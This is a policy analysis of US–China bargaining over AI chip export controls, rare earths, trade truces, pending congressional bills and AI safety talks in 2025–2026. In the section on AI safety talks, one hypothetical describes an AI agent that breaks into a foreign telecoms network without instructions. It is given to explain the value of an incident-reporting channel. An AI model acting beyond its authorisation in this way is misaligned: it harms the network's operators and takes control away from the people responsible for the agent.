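### The Affiliates Rule and the October rules

The next round started on 29 September 2025, when BIS brought the Affiliates Rule into force. Until then, an American exporter could usually sell to a company that was not on the Entity List even if a listed company owned it. Cui Fan, a Chinese specialist in trade law, explains in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that a company now faced the same restrictions as its owners if one or more listed companies together held at least 50 per cent of it. The rule covered owners on the Entity List and the Military End User List. If Huawei owned 30 per cent of a supplier and SMIC owned 25 per cent, for instance, the supplier would lose access to American goods even if it was not listed itself.

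The rule extended to Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because its owner, Wingtech, is a Chinese company on the US Entity List. The Dutch government took powers over Nexperia the day after the rule came into force. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China, and carmakers on several continents began to worry about running out of parts.

MOFCOM's broader response came on 9 October, ten days after the rule. Announcement No. 61 required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before sending certain rare-earth products from one foreign country to another. A product could need a licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of its value. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that people called it China's version of the foreign direct product rule, the American provision that covers chips made in Taiwan. In Farrell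 and Newman's terms, China already had the chokepoint and was now writing the laws needed to use it abroad.

The new rules also required exporters to get licences for rare earths used to develop or make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory with at least 256 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s new rare-earth curbs target chipmaking industry in retaliation to US restrictions*. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced lithography machines, prepared for disruption because its machines contain Chinese rare earths. MOFCOM could now threaten production of the same chips that Washington was keeping from China, although it would have had trouble tracing small amounts of metal through foreign factories.

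Trump replied by threatening an extra 100 per cent tariff and controls on critical software. Less than three weeks later, he met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea.

### What changed hands in Busan

The most detailed account of the 30 October 2025 deal is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations*, which lists what each government would do but doesn't match one side's commitments to the other's.

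| China would | The United States would |
|---|---|
| Suspend the rules of 9 October | Suspend the Affiliates Rule for a year |
| Issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Take 10 percentage points off the tariffs linked to fentanyl |
| Restrict chemicals used to make fentanyl | Keep higher tariffs suspended for a year |
| Buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028 | Extend some tariff exclusions for Chinese goods |
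| End its investigations of American chip companies and let Nexperia's plant export again | Suspend measures against Chinese shipping for a year |

Other accounts identify which concessions were exchanged for each other. Bloomberg's *Trump and Xi Ease Tension With Truce on Tariffs, Rare Earths* (2025) reports that China paused its rare-earth rules in exchange for what Beijing described as a rollback of restrictions on Chinese companies. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs also describes the suspension of the Affiliates Rule as one side of an exchange. These accounts fit the timing, since MOFCOM introduced its rules ten days after the US introduced the Affiliates Rule.

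In this central exchange, each government mostly reversed steps it had taken in the previous five weeks. The Affiliates Rule was in force for 42 days, and parts of China's rules had not yet taken effect. Neither side gained much compared with its position in August, except by showing that it was willing to escalate. None of the American concessions concerned AI chips, HBM or chipmaking machines. Trump had talked of discussing Nvidia's Blackwell chips with Xi, but said afterwards that the chips had not come up.

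Beijing also kept the April licence requirement, which had caused the shortages, when it suspended the rules of October 2025. The White House claimed that the new general licences would in practice remove China's controls. But The Express Tribune's *China has agreed to address US concerns over rare earth shortages* (2026) reports that the April controls still tightly restricted some exports more than six months later.

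The suspensions had time limits. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) first suspended the Affiliates Rule, it set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless it acted again. The rule would return automatically, so Washington would not need a new decision to punish Beijing. This made the threat more credible and gave Chinese subsidiaries only a year of certainty.

### From the Beijing summit to the September extension

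Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the agreement announced there mainly covered ordinary trade. According to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit*, China agreed to buy farm products and Boeing aircraft and readmitted American beef and poultry. The two governments also set up a Board of Trade, but it covered only non-sensitive goods, so they still had no regular place to bargain over chips.

They also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on at least $30 billion of products. The Supreme Court had struck down a core part of Trump's tariffs, and Beijing wanted him to keep to the level agreed before Busan when he restored them. Losing those tariffs probably made export controls more important to Washington, because Trump could no longer threaten new tariffs on China as freely.

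The two governments' accounts differed on rare earths. In *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House presented the visit as a success and said China had promised to address shortages of certain rare earths. The Express Tribune points out that MOFCOM's summary, published a day earlier, did not mention rare earths. The promise is weak because only Washington has announced it, and Beijing can later deny having made it. NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that neither government confirmed the truce would continue after November, although China said an extension would benefit both.

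Restrictions continued during the truce. On 31 May, BIS published guidance confirming that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences for advanced chips, according to CM Trade Law (2026), Crowell & Moring's trade blog. MOFCOM responded mildly, urging Washington to correct its "erroneous practices" without making any threats (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026) reports that later in June China put 10 American companies on its export control list and restricted government purchases from 46. Analysts saw this as a return to tit-for-tat, but the timing alone doesn't show that the chip guidance was the cause.

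Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a shorter extension than either side had once planned. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, announced on 23 September that the truce would run until 10 January 2027. In an interview quoted in *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), he said he had met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, to see whether they could reach "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". Bessent said China was meeting its promise on soybeans but falling short on other farm goods.

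In a Bloomberg Television interview reported in EconoTimes' *Greer says rare-earth shipments must rise for China pact extension* (2026), US trade representative Jamieson Greer later said that the governments had previously agreed to two extensions of six months, but settled on two months because of concerns about compliance. So Washington was using shorter extensions to put pressure on Beijing, but two months is very little for a manufacturer that needs a steady supply of magnets.

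Greer also said in September that the talks had not covered the American chips China could buy under licence, according to Reuters' *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026). If so, Washington kept its H200 policy separate from the trade bargain while China demanded changes to export controls.

### The rule before Shenzhen

In early November both governments carried out the September agreement. BIS extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule. China extended its suspension of the October 2025 rare-earth rules, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). It also kept a 24 per cent tariff suspended and a 10 per cent tariff in place, according to Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026).

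On 16 November, BIS filed its rule on remote access, which limits how much computing power foreign data centres can provide to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, is also one of the main negotiators with Beijing, so the rule was the work of officials who knew and cared about the talks. Greer said that agencies had disagreed over the controls, but that he, Bessent and Lutnick were now aligned.

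The Treasury's role has two possible explanations. Bessent may have wanted something new to trade before January, as Washington had with its restrictions on chip-design software in 2025. Or the administration may have decided that rented chips were too important to leave unrestricted, and given the job to the department best able to judge how Beijing would respond. Greer's public comments favour the second explanation, since he said that the measures closed loopholes in an existing policy and did not offer to withdraw them. But a negotiator who wanted to trade the rule later would probably say the same.

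Beijing objected more strongly than it had in June. The day after BIS filed the rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised "necessary measures", according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (2026). In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), MOFCOM's spokesperson went further, saying that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between Trump and Xi and that China would take countermeasures if Washington insisted on going its own way.

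The White House's list from Busan doesn't include a promise not to impose new chip controls. MOFCOM may be referring to a private promise, or to a general understanding that neither side would escalate. The dispute seriously weakens the truce, because a government can't build trust by keeping its promises if the other side disagrees about what it promised.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen and were friendly in public, but they did not resolve the dispute. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump planned to ask for more purchases of American farm goods. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said agriculture was easier to make progress on than AI or chips. The Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video six days before the Shenzhen meeting.

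Greer said on 20 November that the governments had not agreed on another extension, and that much depended on whether the United States received rare earths "in the volume and pace that we need". He said Xi had acknowledged the need to respond to American requests about licences. Greer also expected both sides to finish a round of tariff cuts by the end of the year. He said the United States had made about half of its cuts and China had not completed its own.

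On 24 November MOFCOM extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports for two months. Without the extension, the ban would have resumed on 28 November. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the ministry, called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The ban on exports to American military users, in the first clause of the same announcement, stayed in force.

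Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) noted that the suspension's new end date roughly matches the end of the truce. The suspension ends 17 days after the truce, so China has kept one measure in reserve in case the January talks fail.

| Date in 2027 | What happens unless a government acts |
|---|---|
| 9 January | American tariff exclusions for 178 categories of Chinese goods end |
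| 10 January | The Affiliates Rule and China's 24 per cent tariff can return |
| 27 January | China's suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban ends |
| 17 February | Existing data centres above the limit need licences to keep serving Chinese customers at that level |

The US has extended 178 tariff exclusions for China to January 9 (IANS, *US extends 178 China tariff exclusions to January 9*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), Scott Kennedy of CSIS says that the leaders might negotiate right up to the January deadline, and that the focus of trade tensions has moved from tariffs to export controls.

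### What has been for sale

The table separates what the governments have traded from what they have only discussed. "Traded" means that a government lifted or granted something for a known return. Suspended measures were also part of exchanges, but they can take effect again on a set date.

| Status | American measures | Chinese measures |
|---|---|---|
| Traded | Controls on chip-design software and ethane; part of the fentanyl tariffs | Rare-earth licences; soybean purchases; investigations of American chip companies |
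| Suspended | Affiliates Rule; measures against Chinese shipping | Rare-earth rules of October 2025; ban on gallium, germanium and antimony; 24 per cent tariff |
| Granted without a visible return | H200 licences; delay in adding companies to the Entity List | None clear |
| Disputed | H20 licences | None |
| No sign of an offer | HBM; Blackwell chips; advanced chipmaking machines; removal of Huawei or SMIC from the Entity List | Exports to American military users |

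It is hard to tell whether the H200 sales were a concession to China. Trump announced them five weeks after the Busan meeting, and the only visible return for the United States is the 25 per cent that Nvidia gives the government. The simpler explanation is that Nvidia persuaded Trump that the sales were good for America. Alternatively, he may have wanted to keep Xi cooperative on rare earths, with China leaving the truce in place in return. That would have been a poor bargain for Washington, which was still complaining about rare earth supplies a year later, after Beijing had turned away most of the chips.

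The delay in listing companies is more likely part of an unspoken bargain. It began around the time of the Busan meeting, and Beijing usually responds to actions like new listings. Neither government has said publicly that it agreed to such a bargain.

Almost all the American measures in the first two rows date from 2025 or concern tariffs and shipping. Beijing has used its leverage effectively against recent measures, but it has so far not changed the controls of 2022 to 2024. This is because Washington imposed some of the 2025 measures partly to trade them, so it lost little by giving them up. It regards the older controls, however, as a way to stay ahead in AI, and members of Congress watch them closely. When the November rule came out, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale", according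 to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

In the example, Washington might lose 15 rather than 6 by easing such a control. Beijing could still get relief by offering more or by threatening a larger cut-off, but only if easing the control were worth more than 15 to Beijing.

### Whether rare earths have made new controls too costly

After Busan, it seemed quite plausible that China's hold on rare earths had ended new American chip controls. Washington had suspended the Affiliates Rule within six weeks of issuing it, left DeepSeek and CXMT off the Entity List, and started licensing H200 exports to China. If every new control risked shutting American factories, an administration that wanted calm markets and soybean sales would avoid imposing any.

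The November rule contradicts the strong version of this claim. It closed the largest source of American computing power for Chinese developers, three days before a summit and eight weeks before the truce was due to end. Washington expected some response from China. Greer said that retaliation would be disproportionate, but that some action would not be unusual. In October, Washington had also ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products, and Xinhua reported that MOFCOM objected strongly.

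So far, Beijing's threat seems to have done Washington little harm. In 2025 MOFCOM announced sweeping rules ten days after the Affiliates Rule, but this time it extended a concession eight days after BIS filed its rule.

Beijing's threat to cut off rare earths can be real and still fail to deter Washington from imposing new controls. Suppose a complete cut-off would do Washington 20 units of harm, and Washington sees a one-in-five chance that a new control will provoke it. The expected harm is 4 units, so a control that Washington values at 6 is still worth imposing. It stops being worthwhile if the chance rises above 30 per cent. Beijing therefore has to convince Washington that retaliation is likely, and it probably made retaliation seem less likely when it extended the gallium suspension a week after promising countermeasures.

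Beijing had reasons to wait, however. The November rule gives existing data centres until February, so much of the harm to Chinese companies has not happened yet. Trump and Xi were due to meet within weeks. A complete cut-off would have given up leverage that Beijing may need more in January, when the truce, the tariffs and the Affiliates Rule are all under discussion. Officials could also retaliate quietly by slowing licences, which would be hard to prove. Greer's complaints about slow shipments began in September, before the rule existed, so they are not evidence of such retaliation.

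A weaker claim has better support, which is that rare earths have affected which controls Washington chooses. The November rule adds no Chinese company to the Entity List, leaves the H200 licences in place and applies mostly to shipments to third countries. Greer stressed that it covered 20 to 25 countries and was not directed only at China. Washington also kept to the specific exchange made in Busan by extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule a week before it issued the new rule. These choices suggest that the administration wanted to restrict China's access to computing power without reviving the measure that had provoked the October rules.

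Any account of Washington's motives is partly guesswork. It may have written the rule about data centres abroad because Chinese companies were renting chips there. It may have avoided new listings to protect soybean sales or Trump's relations with Xi, since rare earths were only one of the things it stood to lose.

The clearer test will come in early 2027. If Beijing restricts rare earths again and Washington weakens the rule before data centres have to comply on 17 February, China will have shown that it can undo a control aimed at frontier AI from the start. If the truce continues and the rule survives, Washington will have good reason to think it can tighten chip controls as long as it does not revive the suspended measures.

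China's rare-earth leverage also weakens with use. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a large stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth miner, and guaranteed it a minimum price so that cheaper Chinese supplies could not drive it out of business. On ChinaTalk, Chris McGuire and the historian Chris Miller discussed how supplies from friendly countries could reduce that leverage. New refineries take years to build, and the heavier rare earths are the hardest to replace, so Beijing will keep much of its leverage for now.

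Beijing will also value relief from American chip controls less if CXMT can replace foreign memory chips, and Washington will value Chinese rare-earth licences less if new mines and refineries open elsewhere. Both governments would therefore get more in return for these concessions now than in a few years, if they are willing to trade them at all.

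## Whether security controls should be negotiable

In its deals with Beijing, Washington has mostly given up controls it imposed in 2025 and kept the older ones on AI chips, memory and chipmaking machines. Some American politicians, former officials and AI executives want Washington to keep holding on to the older controls, because they think a government should never trade away a security control. Others want Washington to trade these controls for concessions before they lose their value, or to let American companies sell more chips even if China gives nothing in return.

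A control is negotiable if the government would ease it in exchange for something unrelated to the danger it addresses, such as soybean purchases. If the danger has passed, or the control does more harm than good, the government has reason to ease it whatever China offers.

### The case against trading

Opponents of trading chip controls for concessions make three claims. The first is that extra chips add to China's military and AI power. The second is that China would keep that gain if a deal broke down, whereas either government can restore a tariff and China can stop buying soybeans. The third is that if Washington trades away one control, Beijing will conclude that the others are negotiable too.

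In *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), committee chair John Moolenaar calls AI chips "foundational to economic growth and military power." The House Foreign Affairs Committee lists military command, surveillance, hacking, nuclear weapons development and autonomous weapons among the chips' uses. In *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, says a shortage of advanced chips is the main thing keeping China from overtaking the United States in AI. Chris McGuire, who served on Joe Biden's National Security Council, argues in the same source that the United States should sell China no AI chips because no rule can allow the sales and still protect American security.

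Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared chip sales to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he would also refuse to sell China chipmaking equipment. Amodei has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips. His comparison is also misleading, because even one nuclear weapon is a serious threat, whereas the effect of AI chips depends on how many China gets.

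### How much the chips would add

The table compares several quantities of H200s with ChinaTalk's April estimate that Chinese companies had 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It counts all of them as H200s, although some of the approved and requested chips were AMD's.

| Quantity | Chips | Added to Chinese computing power | Grok-sized runs in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that Nvidia probably sold by October 2026 | 130,000 | 5% | 0.7 |
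| Reported Chinese limit | 200,000 | 7% | 1.1 |
| Approved by Washington by May 2026 | 879,000 | 31% | 4.7 |
| Requested by exporters by May 2026 | 3.4 million | 121% | 18 |

Khawam estimates that the January 2026 rule allows nearly 900,000 chips, about twice the output then expected from Chinese factories that year. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output alone at 880,000 H100-equivalents, which makes the two amounts closer to equal. On either estimate, the approved chips would have added substantially to China's supply.

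The 879,000 approved chips would matter even more if Chinese companies could no longer rent American ones. Chinese companies rented about 1.03 million of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents as American chips, mostly through the kind of access that the November rule aims to restrict. If they lost all of them, the approved chips would replace about 85 per cent of the loss, so Washington would be offering nearly as much computing power as it cut off.

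We can't tell from the number of chips how much better Chinese models would become, but Chinese researchers think chips matter. In January, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave China at most a 20 per cent chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years, mainly citing the shortage of computing power.

The connection to military power is less direct. Jensen Huang told CNN in July 2025 that China's military would not rely on American chips, because Washington could cut off the supply. The military could also take what it needs from Huawei, so refusing to sell H200s won't keep AI out of Chinese weapons.

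But the sales could help the military. If Alibaba trains on H200s, it needs fewer of Huawei's chips, which leaves more for other users. The military could also adapt the better civilian models that result. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the think tank CNAS, who warn that buyers can redirect the chips once the chips are in China and that the most likely buyers have ties to the military. Large sales would probably give the military better models, but it is much harder to estimate how much they would help in a war.

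### Whether China would keep the gain

If the United States trades access to chips for Chinese soybean purchases or magnet shipments, neither side can take back what it has already delivered or paid. The danger is that China could receive all the chips at once in return for purchases spread over years, then stop buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could reduce this risk by releasing the chips in monthly instalments.

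The advantage from a stock of chips also fades. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, a stock just large enough for one of them today will provide only 4 per cent of the computing power needed for one two years from now. But China would keep the models it had trained in the meantime and could go on using the old chips for inference.

Chipmaking machines are a better example of a gain that lasts. A lithography machine can work for well over a decade, and engineers learn how to improve their own processes by studying it. If Washington allowed a sale of such machines in return for a year of rare-earth licences, it would find the sale very hard to undo.

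Refusing to bargain over chip controls can also do lasting harm, because a long rare-earth shortage could leave the United States with fewer missiles. Trading chip licences for rare-earth magnets would mean accepting one military risk to reduce another. Preventing that shortage is a far better reason to ease a control than selling soybeans, but only if China delivers the magnets.

### Whether one sale puts a price on every control

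According to Khawam, the United States had long held that security controls were not up for negotiation, and the Trump administration's reversals on the H20 and H200 broke with that position. Chinese officials reportedly asked for HBM within about a month of the H20 decision, which fits the claim that one concession invites the next. But China had already lobbied hard for better chips under Biden. Relaxing one control also evidently did not oblige Washington to give up the others, since it has shown no sign of offering HBM since then and tightened the rules on rented chips in November 2026.

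The effect on allies may be more serious. Washington asks the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales of chipmaking machines to China for common security. Their governments will struggle to defend that at home while the US government takes 25 per cent of Nvidia's licensed sales there.

### The case for trading or selling

US officials have defended easing chip controls both as a concession in negotiations with China and as good for America in itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the first argument in July 2025, telling Bloomberg Television that the H20 had been a negotiating chip in the talks in Geneva and London. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser when it approved H200 sales, made the second. He argued that if Chinese AI ran on American chips, Washington would keep its leverage and China would have less reason to build its own chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used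 both arguments within days, linking the H20 to the deal over magnets and hoping to get Chinese developers "addicted".

These two arguments undermine each other. Beijing has no reason to make concessions for access to the chips if Washington wants to sell them anyway. And if the sales are meant to make China dependent, Beijing has a reason to refuse the chips even when they come without conditions.

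Nvidia has the clearest financial interest. Huang complained to investors in 2025 that a Chinese market worth $50 billion was effectively closed to American companies, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, led its lobbying campaign and spoke to officials several times a day. Sacks is a venture capitalist who invests in technology companies. Bessent's Treasury receives the 25 per cent tariff, but he has not consistently favoured sales, since the Treasury also directed the writing of the November rule.

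#### Leverage that loses value

The H200 may soon be worth much less as a concession, because Huawei's 960DT is due in early 2027. Chinese companies will still want H200s while Huawei can't make enough chips, but they will have less reason to want them each year. HBM could be the next to lose its bargaining value if CXMT's expansion succeeds. Access to Nvidia's newest chips should stay valuable for longer.

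This is a good reason to trade some controls soon, but not to lift them without getting anything in return. Washington issued the H200 licences without any visible Chinese concession, so it gave up whatever Beijing might have offered for them.

#### Dependence on American chips

In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang argues that America benefits when the world builds its AI systems on American technology. A developer who uses Nvidia's chips writes software for them, trains engineers on them and helps Nvidia find faults. To switch to Huawei, the developer has to rewrite some of that software and accept delays, as DeepSeek found with R2. Huang also argues that a ban gives Huawei a protected market to grow in.

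Beijing is already protecting that market. Khawam reports that it has limited imports of Nvidia's chips and required companies to buy Chinese ones alongside them. Wei Shaojun, of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media that the purpose of importing chips was to catch up. A policy of making China dependent on American chips can't achieve much if Beijing keeps imports low.

While Huawei can't meet demand, a ban on selling H200s to China mainly lets it charge more for its Ascend chips. A large supply of H200s would lower Ascend prices and leave Huawei with less money for its next generation of chips. This is the best argument for permitting sales during the shortage, but it holds only if Beijing allows the imports, and China's AI developers would benefit from the H200s immediately.

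China's dependence on American chips is also hard to use as leverage. Washington can do so only by threatening to stop supplies, and every such threat, like the halt to H20 sales in April 2025, gives Chinese companies another reason to find other suppliers.

#### Money for research

The 879,000 approved chips would bring in $22 billion to $31 billion at $25,000 to $35,000 each. If Nvidia earned its usual gross margin of 75 per cent and paid the 25 per cent tariff itself, it would keep about half of that before its other costs. That $11 billion to $15 billion could pay for a great deal of research.

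But Nvidia gains the full amount only if it couldn't sell these chips elsewhere or use the same memory and factory time to make others it could sell. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) describes shortages of manufacturing capacity, packaging and memory. H200s already built for China are a partial exception, because they need no more factory time. Even so, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so its research can't depend on these sales.

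#### Costs to companies and allies

Controls also hurt companies that have no say in them. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues that each new control invites retaliation and harms private firms and allies "without creating stable leverage".

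These costs are a reason to repeal a badly designed control or compensate the companies it hurts. They don't justify Washington keeping the control until China makes concessions, since ASML would keep losing sales while the two governments bargained. Triolo's point is an equally strong argument against imposing controls in order to trade them away.

### What the law lets a president trade

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and Congress has delegated much of its power over exports to the president, mainly through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act allows controls that protect national security or significantly further foreign policy, and directs the government to use them only as far as necessary. The foreign policy purpose is broad enough to cover most bargains with China. The Act also exempts decisions by the Bureau of Industry and Security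 (BIS) from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court.

The Act forbids BIS to charge a fee for considering a licence, which is another reason to doubt that the 15 per cent payment on H20s was legal. It therefore restricts a president's power to charge for relief from the controls more than his power to grant it.

Congress can take back some of the power it delegated. In a defence law for 1999, it transferred control of commercial satellite exports from the Commerce Department to the stricter State Department because it was concerned about technology reaching China.

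### The bills before Congress

Three bills on chips are now part of the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that a senior House Republican released the text on 8 December and that the House could vote within the week. Congress is on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

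| Bill | Main effect | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Gives American customers priority over buyers in China | Passed the Senate in 2025, but Congress dropped it from that year's defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and gives Congress a review of other advanced chips | In the House text; not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Requires companies to track the location or inventory of exported AI chips | In the House text; not yet law |
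| MATCH Act | Presses allies to restrict more chipmaking machines | In the House text; not yet law |

Nvidia and the White House lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, but the administration later put its main idea into the January 2026 rule on the H200, according to WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026).

The other bills gained support after Huang admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang denies giving her sensitive information. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, he defended selling older chips to China, which Republican senator Katie Britt called "totally unacceptable", according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

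The AI OVERWATCH Act would give a president less freedom to offer some chips than others. He could not offer Blackwells until about mid-2028. He could offer H200s, but the Commerce Department would first have to certify to Congress that the exports would not reduce American supply, break the rules on users or give unauthorised customers remote access. The Act would also prohibit blanket approvals, so every export would need a licence.

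Congress would have 30 days to block such a licence under the procedure used for arms sales, according to FDD Action (2026), a group that supports the bill. This power is weak because the president can veto a blocking resolution, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both houses. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to stop arms sales this way since the 1970s, none of them successful. Congress has had more influence when the administration privately notifies committee leaders, who can object before a sale becomes official. That depends on goodwill between Congress and the administration, which may be scarce here.

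A ban could strengthen the American position in the talks. Schelling observed that a negotiator who can't make a concession is hard to pressure into making it, and Trump could truthfully tell Xi that he could not offer Blackwells. But he would also have one fewer way to end a rare-earth cut-off quickly. The Act's restrictions concern processors, so he could apparently still offer separately sold HBM or remove companies from the Entity List, which Beijing wants more. Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to supply chains when they were first added to the defence bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

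Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027, just before the trade truce is due to end. They are unlikely to make chip deals easier. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, supports all three bills. In her opening statement (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*), she accused Huang's allies in the administration of profiting from chip sales. Democrats will be able to call hearings and demand documents about any new bargain. They would still need Republican votes to override a veto, but many Republicans might join them, since the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2.

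### What allied governments can allow or refuse

Several of the concessions China wants also depend on other governments. ASML needs Dutch licences to sell China its more advanced lithography machines, and Japan has its own controls on equipment from companies such as Tokyo Electron. If Trump promised Xi better machines, he would need the Dutch and Japanese governments to agree. They might welcome the sales, but could reasonably ask why they had given them up for years.

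The MATCH Act would write export controls into statute, leaving a president less freedom to trade them away. It would also give allies less say over their own exports. Faisal reports that they would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. McGuire says that negotiators softened the bill but that it would still ban the use of American technology in several advanced tools that companies may now export to China. ASML would also need American permission to service restricted machines there.

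South Korea matters most for memory. Samsung and SK Hynix could supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Huawei if Washington and Seoul both allowed it, and they would gain a large customer. But HBM is scarce everywhere, so they would have to divert it from buyers such as Nvidia or build new factories. They also need American approval for new equipment at their memory plants in China, which gives them a strong reason to follow US policy.

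Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list in June 2025, so TSMC would need Taiwanese permission to supply them even if Washington removed them from the Entity List. Taiwan also keeps TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes at home under its N-2 rule. In the DigiChina forum, Feifei Hung warns that the United States and China are increasingly deciding Taiwan's future in talks that don't include it. Taiwan's government has reason to resist any bargain that makes China less dependent on Taiwanese factories, because that dependence helps protect the island.

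## Export controls and talks on AI safety

Congress and allied governments can limit which chip controls a president eases, but they have less say over what he asks for in return. Besides soybean purchases and rare earth exports, he could ask China for commitments on AI safety, such as limits on dangerous models or warnings about accidents.

Linkage means that progress on one issue depends on progress on another. Beijing could refuse to discuss AI safety until Washington eases the chip controls. Washington could offer to ease them in exchange for a safety commitment. Or the two governments could agree on safety rules and use the controls to enforce them, for instance by selling chips only to data centres that admit inspectors.

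China has broken off talks over American policy before, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The closest precedent for enforcement through export controls is the nuclear trade. Since 1992 the main exporters have generally sold reactors and fuel to countries without nuclear weapons only if those countries open all their nuclear sites to international inspectors.

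### What the official talks have produced

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. They announced no agreement, and Joe Biden's administration never held a second round. At a summit in Lima that November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

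Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed shared AI safety standards in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The US trade representative said afterwards that chip controls had not come up.

Anthropic's Mythos model had made the subject more urgent. In DigiChina's forum on the summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says China at first suspected American hype or a pretext for restricting Chinese access, then began to worry that American companies would keep such models to themselves while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks remained vulnerable to attack. Lee thinks this gives Beijing a real incentive to support rules on misuse and crisis communication.

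The United States and China next held talks on AI in September, as part of their regular economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Days later, at a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

Such a channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese telecoms network without instructions to do so. Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the US government was attacking them, and a prompt explanation might stop them from retaliating. But the governments have not said what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

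American officials said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should take part in military decisions and that AI needs some minimum guardrails.

| Talks | Result | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Exchange of views | China objects to American restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Statement on human control of nuclear use | BIS restricts HBM 16 days later |
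| Beijing, May 2026 | Safety discussed, nothing signed | Not discussed, according to the US trade representative |
| Washington, September 2026 | Regular dialogue and incident channel | No relief announced |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Understandings on military decisions and guardrails | The rule on rented chips takes effect the same day |

### Two accounts of the same agreements

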